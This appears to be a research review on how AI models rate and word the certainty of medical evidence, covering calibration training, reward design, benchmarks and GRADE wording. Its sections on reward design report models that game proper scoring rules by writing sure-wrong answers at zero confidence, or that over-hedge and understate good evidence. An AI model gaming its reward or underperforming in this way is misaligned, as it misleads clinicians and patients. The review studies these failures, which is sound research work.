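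The scores were better ordered for recommendations from the American Heart Association. The association labels evidence from A, for several randomised trials or a meta-analysis, down to C, for limited data or expert opinion. When asked to score the evidence from 1 to 5, the model gave recommendations an average of about 4.1 or 4.2 for level A, about 3.9 for level B and between 3.6 and 3.8 for level C. The averages for levels A and C differ by only about half a point, so a clinician who saw a single score of 3.9 would learn very little from it.

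Wording may also explain some of that order. The association uses set phrases to show the strength of its recommendations, such as "is reasonable" for a moderate one, and stronger recommendations tend to have better evidence. A model could give higher scores to firmer phrases without using any information about the trials.

The models had particular trouble when the right answer was that there wasn't enough evidence. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to 622 of the 1,054 questions of this kind. GPT-5 did better but still identified only 37% of them. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, GPT-5 correctly wrote that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but still answered "yes".

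Real users may see more of these mistakes than the benchmark suggests. GPT-5 correctly answered 67.8% of the questions that GPT-4o had written, but only 48.7% of the 75 questions written by three reviewers, who often asked whether there was enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) tested a slightly newer model, GPT-5.2, in December 2025. They wrote a short patient case for each of 59 statements in European guidelines on bowel endoscopy and asked the model what the guidelines would recommend. Three experts then judged whether each answer's content matched the guideline and whether its wording suited the strength of the recommendation and the evidence.

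| | Content matched | Wording suited |
|---|---|---|
| All 59 statements | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence (41) | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence (18) | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| All 59, after asking the model to consider the evidence | 96.6% | 94.9% |

The model reproduced weakly supported recommendations almost as accurately as well-supported ones, but it often made them sound too firm. Instructing it to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence fixed most of this. This suggests the model had, or could find, at least some of the information it needed but left it out unless asked. Similarly, Yun and colleagues found that models could often detect spin but ignored it when they rated a treatment.

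The model may also have improved simply by becoming more cautious about everything. The experts mainly judged wording unsuitable when it was too assertive, so general caution could have raised the model's score even if it didn't know which recommendations had weak support. The experts also knew each statement's official strength when they judged the wording. Maida and colleagues didn't compare grades stated by the model with the official ones, so the study can't show whether the model would have recalled the official grades correctly or invented some.

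*Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and ChatGPT-5* tested the two models on guidelines for spinal fractures. Their answers were more accurate where the guideline had clinical evidence behind it, but they were better at acknowledging their limits where the guideline had found insufficient evidence. The paper recommends labels that show the recommendation's grade, with a link to the guideline text.

### Looking the rating up

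A model that can search doesn't have to rely on memory. When Wang and Chen gave the models the abstract of the right review, more than 90% of their answers to the clinical questions were correct. With three abstracts from an ordinary PubMed search that left out the review itself, accuracy was 75% for GPT-5 and 80% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures don't cover evidence grades. Copying a grade from an abstract that states it should be easy, but if none of the three search results contains one, the model has to make its own judgement or say that it found no rating.

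A system can distinguish those two cases by storing published ratings as data. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) does this for about 40,000 guidelines, textbooks and similar documents. It records the source type, the certainty the source reported and the strength of the recommendation in separate fields, and doesn't infer any of them from the others. Each medical claim links to the exact passage and document version behind it, so the developers can find the claims to recheck when a guideline changes.

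A chatbot built this way could show a clinician the published rating and the passage it came from. If the field were empty, it could report that nobody had rated the evidence. The clinician would still have to check that the rating covers the same patients, comparison and outcome.

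## Training a model to state graded certainty

A chatbot can copy a published rating when one exists. Otherwise, it has to judge the evidence itself, which ordinary training does little to teach. Several research groups have trained models to state how confident they are in their answers, with good results on trivia and mathematics and some on medical exam questions. Nearly all of this research concerns model confidence, so using the same methods to teach certainty of evidence would require changing the training data and the reward.

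### Why ordinary training favours firm answers

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with a known answer, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

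Suppose a developer trains a model on the question "Does propolis help people with mouth ulcers?", whose answer key is "yes". The answer "Yes, it helps" scores 1. The answer "It may help, but the evidence is weak" is more useful to a patient, but it can't score higher than 1, and it scores 0 if the grader doesn't count it as a yes.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests that count only right answers have the same flaw. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, they had the model answer each question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who chose by accuracy would have rejected this method.

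Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 75% for a penalty of 3. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four leading models they tested scored below zero without this remedy, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining.

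Rewarding abstention doesn't solve the problem for medical evidence, though, because a rating of "very low" certainty is itself an answer that can be right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues sort responses into right, wrong and no answer, which leaves no place for a graded statement. They say it would be desirable to adapt tests to wording such as "I would guess".

Developers also train models on people's preferences. People choose between pairs of answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that standard reward models favour answers that state high confidence. Ulmer and colleagues, cited in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), found that models tend to prioritise decisiveness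 over expressing uncertainty. Someone comparing two answers about propolis can easily see which is clearer, but would have to look up the trials to see which states the right level of certainty.

### Calibration and scoring rules

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

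$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 right (70%), then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). Its error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12.

A model that gave 66% confidence for all 100 of those answers would have a calibration error of zero, because 66 were right, but users couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which here is the probability that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

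Measuring calibration takes many answers, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each one. A scoring rule provides that score by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A scoring rule is "proper" if a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds.

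Certainty levels need a rule that respects their order, because calling low-certainty evidence "high" is a worse mistake than calling it "moderate". The ranked probability score does this by adding up a Brier penalty at each of the three boundaries between the four levels:

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} (F_k - O_k)^2$$

The levels run from 1 (very low) to 4 (high), and $F_k$ is the probability the model assigns to level $k$ or lower. $O_k$ is 1 if the reviewers' rating is level $k$ or lower, and 0 otherwise.

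Suppose a model's probabilities for a claim are 0.1 for very low, 0.5 for low, 0.3 for moderate and 0.1 for high. The values of $F_k$ are then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the reviewers chose "low", the penalty for reporting these probabilities is 0.1² + 0.4² + 0.1², or 0.18. If they chose "high", it is 0.1² + 0.6² + 0.9², or 1.18. Averaging over all four possible ratings, weighted by the model's own probabilities, gives the expected penalty for each report it could make:

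| Report | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.42 |
| 25% for each level | 0.475 |
| "Low" | 0.60 |
| "Moderate" | 0.80 |
| "Very low" | 1.40 |
| "High" | 1.60 |

When the model names a single level, the penalty is the number of levels it is off by. "Low" is the best single word here, but reporting the full probabilities gives a lower penalty because they include the real chance that the rating is moderate. The score discourages vagueness only mildly, since spreading the probability evenly adds 0.055 to the penalty of an honest report.

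### Fine-tuning on graded claims

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the output that developers want. Lin, Hilton and Evans used it in 2022 to teach GPT-3 to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 learned to predict confidence from a question and an answer, with observed accuracy as the target.

For certainty of evidence, the training target would be the expert reviewers' grade, paired with the claim and ideally the studies behind it. The 13,440 Cochrane ratings that Šuster and colleagues used to train their much smaller network would suit this purpose. Tayebi Arasteh's collection is larger, with 20,611 graded claims, but software that estimates risk of bias produced nearly all of its labels.

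In that collection, a claim's grade is also closely associated with whether the claim is labeled "true" (Cramér's V is 0.614 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model fine-tuned on these claims could learn to describe whatever sounds true as well supported, which is the confusion the training should remove.

Even with good labels, ordinary fine-tuning ignores the order of the grades. It penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word. If that word is "low", the penalty is the same whether the remaining probability went to "moderate" or "high". The model also writes only one grade. If it gives "low" a probability of 50% and "moderate" 30%, a clinician sees only "low". Developers could train the model to write out a probability for each of the four grades, or have their software read these from its next-word probabilities.

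### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, developers can score stated confidence directly. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. The model answered a question and then, in a separate step, gave its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithm of the stated probability if the answer was right, and the logarithm of one minus that probability if it was wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence therefore earned a reward of −2.30 before rescaling, while a right one earned −0.11. Training affected only how the model stated its confidence, so its accuracy hardly changed.

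Damani and colleagues trained answers and confidence together, using a model called Qwen2.5 7B. Their reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 20%, while a wrong one earns −0.81 and −0.04 respectively. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, stating confidence $p$ maximizes the expected reward, which is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

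The table shows how the two methods performed. For Bani-Harouni and colleagues, "without" means the original model. For Damani and colleagues, it means a model trained only to give right answers.

| Study and test | ECE without | ECE with | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni: trivia, as in training | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Bani-Harouni: common sense | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
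| Bani-Harouni: medical exams (MedQA) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Damani: multi-step questions, as in training | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Damani: six other sets of questions | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Both methods nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but reduced it less on other kinds. The medical result is encouraging because the model had trained only on trivia. But it got just 52% of the exam questions right, and its AUROC of 0.66 means that if you compared a wrong answer with a right one, the wrong one would have higher confidence about a third of the time. Damani and colleagues didn't test medical questions, but on unfamiliar topics their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

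Their multi-step questions are the closest to grading evidence. Each question came with several paragraphs, but the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two-thirds of the examples. A well-calibrated model has to lower its confidence when the text no longer supports an answer. Just prompting a conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. But a missing paragraph is a much simpler flaw than an unblinded trial or a wide confidence interval.

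*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence that a model states during its reasoning as well as with its answer. Much of the recent medical work concerns questions about images such as X-rays. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that no prompting strategy consistently improved calibration on such questions, which is an argument for training. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) fine-tuned two models with a loss based partly on the Brier score. Across three sets of medical image questions, it achieved the best average calibration of the methods it compared. *CARE* (2026) rewards high confidence in correct answers about medical images and penalises it in wrong ones, while *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses the logarithmic rule to train confidence in radiology reports. In all of these medical studies, the confidence is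 about whether the model read the image correctly, not about the evidence for any treatment.

### How training can produce too much hedging

A badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers. If the reward is the Brier penalty alone, a model can minimize the penalty by writing an answer that is sure to be wrong and giving it 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets of questions. The logarithmic rule had the same effect. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the answers out of the training.

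A reward for right answers helps only if it is large enough relative to the Brier penalty. If developers double that penalty in Damani and colleagues' formula, a calibrated answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p - 2p(1-p)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right would then score higher on average by writing "Unknown" with zero confidence. When Tan and colleagues doubled the penalty, accuracy on questions with missing paragraphs fell from 63% to 53% for the easy ones and from 21% to 10% for the hard ones. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell to almost zero.

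Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that are proper but penalise small errors in one direction more than in the other. The trained models generally leaned the way the theory predicted. One of the more cautious rewards also reduced accuracy on the easier problems in that mathematics set from 53% to 33%, so a reward that in theory gives a model no reason to answer wrongly can still make it less accurate in training.

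A model grading evidence can hedge too much by spreading its probabilities across the levels or by stating a grade that is too low. A low grade is still a claim about the studies. Telling a parent that the evidence on antibiotics for ear pain is very low-certainty when it is high-certainty is as wrong as the reverse, and the ranked probability score gives both errors a penalty of 3. Developers who consider overstatement more dangerous could penalise it more heavily, but they would have to keep the score proper, as Tan and colleagues did with their cautious rewards. If they doubled the penalty for overstatement at each boundary, the model would score best by reporting lower grades than its own estimates support.

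### Training on what readers conclude

The methods so far score a number or a grade, but people usually read sentences. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained Llama 2 7B on what readers conclude from its text. Their method has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same topic. A stronger model merges them into one summary, stating more confidence in claims that appeared more often, and Llama learns to imitate these summaries.
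2. Llama writes a new paragraph. A simulated reader uses it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a related question, and Llama's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

On trivia questions, human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and they were right at least as often. The improvement carried over to BioASQ, a set of expert-written biomedical questions, but Band and colleagues tested that only with a simulated reader. They also told readers to ignore what they already knew, which a doctor wouldn't do.

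When asked for a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne is from South Africa. A reader would rightly doubt both countries but would have no reason to think of the right one. The model also made vaguer claims in its biographies, and Band and colleagues think this partly explains why a higher share of its claims were correct. A medical model could likewise write that a treatment "may affect some patients", which is hardly ever wrong. To prevent this, developers would have to decide what the claim says before the model rates its certainty.

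Band and colleagues' approach could be adapted to certainty of evidence. A reader would see a sentence such as "propolis may reduce pain" and assign a probability to each of the four certainty levels, and the ranked probability score would compare these probabilities with the reviewers' rating. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) improved calibration by fine-tuning a model to hedge in words, but notes that people interpret the same hedge very differently. A model trained on one simulated reader might therefore mislead many real readers.

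### Retrieving a published grade

If reviewers have already rated the evidence, a model may only need to find their rating. Gumus (2026) tested this in *EvidenceAgentBench* with 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four openly available models, used without further training, searched medical databases and wrote answers that included a GRADE level. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

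The models' average scores were between 0.84 and 0.90 when they could find the review, but fell to between 0.32 and 0.57 when the software hid the review and everything published after the reviewers' search. When Gumus let the models exchange twice as many messages with the search tools, their ranking in the second test changed, so their scores depended partly on how long they could work.

Even when the review was available, the most frequent failure was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. This occurred in 19% to 33% of answers, depending on the model, and the wording was too strong in 78% of those cases. The failure rate was 2.3% when the model had read the review and 29.8% when it had never retrieved it. The models chose what to read, so the two groups of questions may have differed in difficulty. But copying "low-certainty evidence" from an abstract is also much easier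 than working out the certainty from the trials.

These results suggest that training a model to report published certainty ratings would be simpler than training it to judge certainty itself. Developers could reward the model for searching for a review, reporting its rating for the right outcome, and saying when it has found none. A program could check most of this against the search record and the published text. This training wouldn't help with claims nobody has rated.

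### How health evaluations score hedging

Developers often use benchmarks to decide which version of a model to release, so how a benchmark scores hedging can influence how models write. HealthBench, from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own criteria written by physicians. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the benchmark to test a medical assistant made by their company, Synduct. They explain that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points, then limited to the range 0 to 1.

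One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which includes cases where the medical evidence is weak. The accuracy criteria can also reward a model for signalling that evidence is unclear. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to provide more information. A response earns 5 points for hedging appropriately and 5 for addressing the question and recommending professional advice.

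The uncertainty in that conversation comes from missing facts about the patient. A model could learn to handle such requests well and still describe a small, flawed trial as convincing. A criterion for "appropriate hedging" also doesn't specify how much hedging is appropriate, so "probably" and "may" could both earn full points even though GRADE uses them for different levels of certainty. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival benchmark, criticises HealthBench for not formally linking its criteria to the strength of medical evidence. GAPS generates its own criteria from clinical guidelines, using GRADE.

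Gumus's benchmark scores certainty more directly. An answer earns 2 points for stating a GRADE level within one step of the review's and 1 point for wording that matches the exact level. It loses 3 points for overclaiming, which includes stating a level more than one step too high, and 2 points for refusing a harmless question. An answer that states too low a level can miss out on points but doesn't lose any for it.

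This leaves room for over-hedging. Of the 64 questions with a certainty rating, 9 are rated very low, 20 low, 23 moderate and 12 high. A model that ignored the evidence, always answered "low" and always wrote "may" would earn 124 of the 192 points for level and wording, with no penalties for overclaiming. One that always answered "moderate" would earn 133 but lose 27 on the very low questions. Gumus wrote the criteria alone, and physicians are still reviewing them, so the balance may change. Using the current version as a training reward would risk producing a model that calls good evidence "low".

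### From model confidence to certainty of evidence

To adapt these methods, developers would first have to change the label. Damani and colleagues label each answer as right or wrong. A model trained that way might learn to answer "yes" to the propolis question with 90% confidence, even if the trials are weak, because such answers usually match the answer key. The label should instead be the reviewers' grade for a precisely stated claim, including the outcome and any threshold for an important effect.

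Tan and colleagues describe two ways a model could respond when information is missing. It could answer "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or it could guess and assign the guess almost no confidence. They leave open which is better. For medical evidence, the first is closer to what readers need, because the lack of good studies is the finding the model should convey.

The model would also need the studies. If it sees only the claim, a model rewarded for matching the grade will learn to rely on memory, the claim's wording and the most common ratings. A model that always reported the shares of each grade in Šuster and colleagues' data would have an average ranked probability score of about 0.53 on similar claims. It would be perfectly calibrated without reading anything, so a trained model has to beat that score before its grades are informative about a particular claim. Developers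 would have to supply the trial reports and withhold the review, because reviewers often state the rating in its text. Training on these reports would take a lot of computing time. Bani-Harouni and colleagues needed seven days on one graphics card to train a small model on short trivia questions, and a single body of evidence can include dozens of long reports.

Reviewers often disagree about a rating, so developers can score the model against each reviewer's rating separately instead of picking one. If one reviewer chose "low" and another "moderate", a model that gives each level a 50% probability has an average penalty of 0.25, while a model that gives either level 100% has an average penalty of 0.5. The model therefore learns to report how reviewers are likely to divide. Developers should tell users that the probabilities describe reviewers' likely ratings, since reviewers can agree on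 a wrong rating.

The training algorithm also affects calibration. For a model, a split between reviewers is much like a chance outcome. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, made them highly overconfident about chance outcomes even with a proper scoring rule, while two other algorithms produced well-calibrated models. GRPO compares several answers to the same question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. This division caused the overconfidence, and Tan and colleagues left it out.

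Developers may be able to prevent some disagreement among raters before training begins. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the odds of physicians disagreeing about an answer were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, while genuine medical ambiguity made no difference. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, and judging a chatbot's answer differs from rating evidence. But raters of evidence also disagree when they lack a threshold or a pooled estimate, so developers who commission new ratings should provide both.

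## Putting a rating into words

After a model rates how certain the evidence is, it has to put that rating into words, and the rating can get lost in the wording. Readers may miss the difference between "may reduce" and "probably reduces", and another model may drop the qualifier when it summarises the text.

### GRADE's standard statements

Review authors have used many phrases to describe weak evidence, including "limited evidence", "insufficient evidence" and "no evidence to support". *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) offers standard statements to replace them. Each statement combines the size of the effect with a qualifier, such as "probably", for the certainty. Reviewers first choose the certainty level, then judge whether the effect is large, moderate, small but important, or too small to matter.

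In Core GRADE, Guyatt and colleagues use a simpler set that distinguishes only a benefit, an important benefit, and little or no benefit. The table applies both sets to the asthma drug, which prevents an estimated 20 attacks per 1,000 patients. It assumes that the reviewers consider this a moderate effect and that patients would care about a difference of 10.

| Certainty | Santesso and colleagues | Core GRADE |
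|---|---|---|
| High | The drug reduces asthma attacks | The drug has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The drug probably reduces asthma attacks | The drug likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The drug may reduce asthma attacks | The drug may have an important benefit |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the drug's effect on asthma attacks | We are very uncertain about whether the drug has a benefit |

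The certainty of a benefit was low in the worked example, so the reviewer should write that the drug "may reduce" attacks. A reviewer who considers 20 fewer attacks a small but important effect would add "slightly".

As with Core GRADE's thresholds, reviewers judge the size of an effect in absolute terms. They should use the estimate rather than the confidence interval, because the interval's width already affects the certainty rating. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and patients would care about a change of 1 point. If the certainty is low, the reviewer should write that the treatment may increase quality of life. Writing "no effect" because the interval includes zero would be a mistake, though MedEvidence's answer key sometimes counts it as correct. If the estimate were only 0.3 points, the reviewer would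 write that the treatment may have little to no effect.

Santesso and colleagues developed the statements through workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in review or guideline methods. Respondents accepted "probably" and "likely" for moderate certainty but had more trouble with the wording for low certainty. Some pointed out that "may" can mean "may or may not". Half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural. The researchers had planned to revise a statement if 40% of respondents found it unacceptable. "Suggests" was unacceptable to 57%, but "the evidence suggests" is on the final list.

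For very low certainty, Santesso and colleagues changed "we are uncertain" to "the evidence is very uncertain" because respondents thought readers could misinterpret the original wording. Core GRADE has returned to "we are very uncertain". The 2020 list also includes the statement that a treatment "may not reduce" an outcome, for low certainty of little or no effect. A patient could easily take that as a warning that the treatment sometimes fails.

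The survey shows which wording specialists find acceptable, but not what patients understand by it.

### What readers understand

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomised trials that tested understanding, one in the United States and one in Norway. Participants read a summary of a real study of whether wearing glasses reduces the chance of catching covid-19. The summary described the overall uncertainty in GRADE's wording, in plainer language or not at all, and came with or without a margin of error. The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians. The table shows how many of those who saw no margin of error correctly judged the uncertainty of the benefit.

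| Wording of the uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Even with plain language, nearly two-thirds of the Americans and almost half of the Norwegians answered incorrectly. Ordinary readers might do worse, because Holst and colleagues excluded people who finished in under three minutes or failed attention checks.

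Holst and colleagues conclude that plain language was better than no explicit wording, but that GRADE's wording was not. This doesn't establish that plain language is better than GRADE's wording. Combining the two countries' results gives 44% correct for plain language and 37% for GRADE. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 points in GRADE's favour to 17 points in favour of plain language.

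Between 21% and 36% of readers who saw a margin of error understood the statistical uncertainty, compared with at most 4% of those who didn't see one.

Trained readers also find the qualifiers difficult. For *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026), two people with relevant expertise sorted 213 recent summaries as conclusive (moderate- or high-certainty evidence), inconclusive (low-certainty evidence) or unclear. Under those definitions, "probably works" should normally be conclusive and "may help" inconclusive. But the raters had trouble interpreting both phrases consistently, and their agreement (kappa) was only 0.57.

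The researchers then gave GPT-4o the same definitions. It matched the experts' final labels for 74.2% of the summaries, while always answering "inconclusive" would have matched 51.6%. Two smaller models that the researchers had trained on older summaries matched 34.3% and 44.1%.

GPT-4o's kappa was also 0.57, which Mijatović and colleagues interpret as a sign that it mirrors expert judgement. But the two kappas aren't quite comparable, because the researchers compared GPT-4o with labels the experts had settled on together, which probably contain fewer mistakes than one expert's own labels. The three categories also can't show whether GPT-4o distinguishes "reduces" from "probably reduces", because both count as conclusive.

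### Whether stating low certainty costs trust

A writer can avoid some of the trouble with "may" by stating explicitly how certain the evidence is, but public health officials might worry that people will then ignore their advice. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* (Schneider, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two experiments with 2,140 Americans. Participants saw a graphic showing how much eye protection reduces the chance of covid-19 infection or transmission. In the first experiment, 949 people saw the same figures with the evidence labelled either "low" or "high", then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. Cohen's d expresses the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

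| Average rating | "Low" | "High" | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness of the information | 4.11 | 4.74 | 0.39 |
| Effectiveness of eye protection | 4.16 | 4.64 | 0.27 |
| Likelihood of wearing it in busy places | 3.47 | 3.85 | 0.18 |

People evidently noticed and used the label, although the effects were small. These ratings did not differ significantly by whether the graphic used the word "quality" or "certainty" to describe the evidence, though people found "quality" slightly easier to understand.

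The second experiment included a group who saw no label. People who saw the label "low" trusted the information less than this group (d = 0.25) and thought eye protection was less effective (d = 0.19). Those who saw "high" didn't differ significantly from those who saw no label. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. The results are consistent with this, though a non-significant difference can't prove it. If they are right, a model that reports weak evidence without its certainty rating will mislead people even when its figures are correct.

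Schneider and colleagues describe the loss of trust as an ethical dilemma for communicators. But they asked people how trustworthy, accurate and reliable the information was, and those answers should be lower when the evidence is poor, so a label that left them unchanged would have failed. A fall in trust in whoever published the graphic would be more serious, but their three questions didn't measure that. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) reached a reassuring conclusion, which is also their paper's title: *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*.

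GRADE tables often also show the level with symbols, usually up to four filled circles. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier comparisons of symbols with letters, but note that less research exists on how people react to the level itself.

### Whether models keep the wording

Yun and colleagues found that spin passes into models' plain-language summaries almost unchanged. Careful wording doesn't survive as well. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion "generalised" if it met at least one of three conditions:

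- It described a whole category of people or things without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

For example, one abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option". The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

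| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee also had some models summarise 100 full articles that specialists had already summarised for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'.

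These figures measure how broad a claim is, not how certain it is. Peters and Chin-Yee note that the models' broad claims often contained hedges such as "may" and "suggests". By their definition, GRADE's statement "the drug reduces asthma attacks" is also generalised, and a reviewer with high-certainty evidence would be right to use it. It becomes a problem when a model bases that sentence on a single trial, because readers of Cochrane reviews have learned to associate it with high certainty. Other readers may take it differently. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and models don't interpret such sentences the same way.

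In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured changes in certainty directly. They had models rewrite sentences from scientific papers as news and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the new version sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. Its judgements matched the average human rating better than a typical person's did (rank correlations of 0.47 versus 0.34). The table shows the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies.

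| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models made radiology sentences sound more certain more often than less certain. GPT-5.4 did the opposite on news, so models don't consistently overstate certainty. The same judge found a change in certainty in 24% of the versions journalists wrote, but the journalists may have had other information to draw on. Companies have released stronger models since this test.

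Human raters often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, so some of the recorded changes are probably noise. Because noise would add to the counts in both directions, the imbalance between them is better evidence of a problem than the total number of changes.

Summarising a review involves longer texts. When five smaller models worked on 500 whole abstracts, they changed the certainty of between 15% and 25% of the claims, and strengthened claims 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Belem and colleagues consider these results preliminary because they haven't fully checked the judge's performance on whole documents against human raters.

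Repeated rewriting can exaggerate certainty further. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40% did after five. Such repeated rewriting could become common, since a patient might read a model's summary of a doctor's letter that another model had already simplified.

Instructions help somewhat. Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty. When the models rewrote news, this cut the share of sentences with changed certainty from 64% to 42%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases. But a patient usually reads only one summary, so an understatement in someone else's summary doesn't make up for an overstatement in theirs.

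Another simple remedy is to reduce the randomness in how a model chooses words, which helped in one of the two studies and hurt in the other. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that it increased changes in certainty, mostly by making claims stronger. Both results could be right, because a summary can keep a claim's narrow scope and still drop the word "may".

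Neither study counted errors in GRADE levels. Researchers could count them by giving models GRADE's standard statements to summarise and asking readers which level each summary implies. A model that turned "may reduce" into "reduces" would be off by two levels.

### Three ways to present a rating

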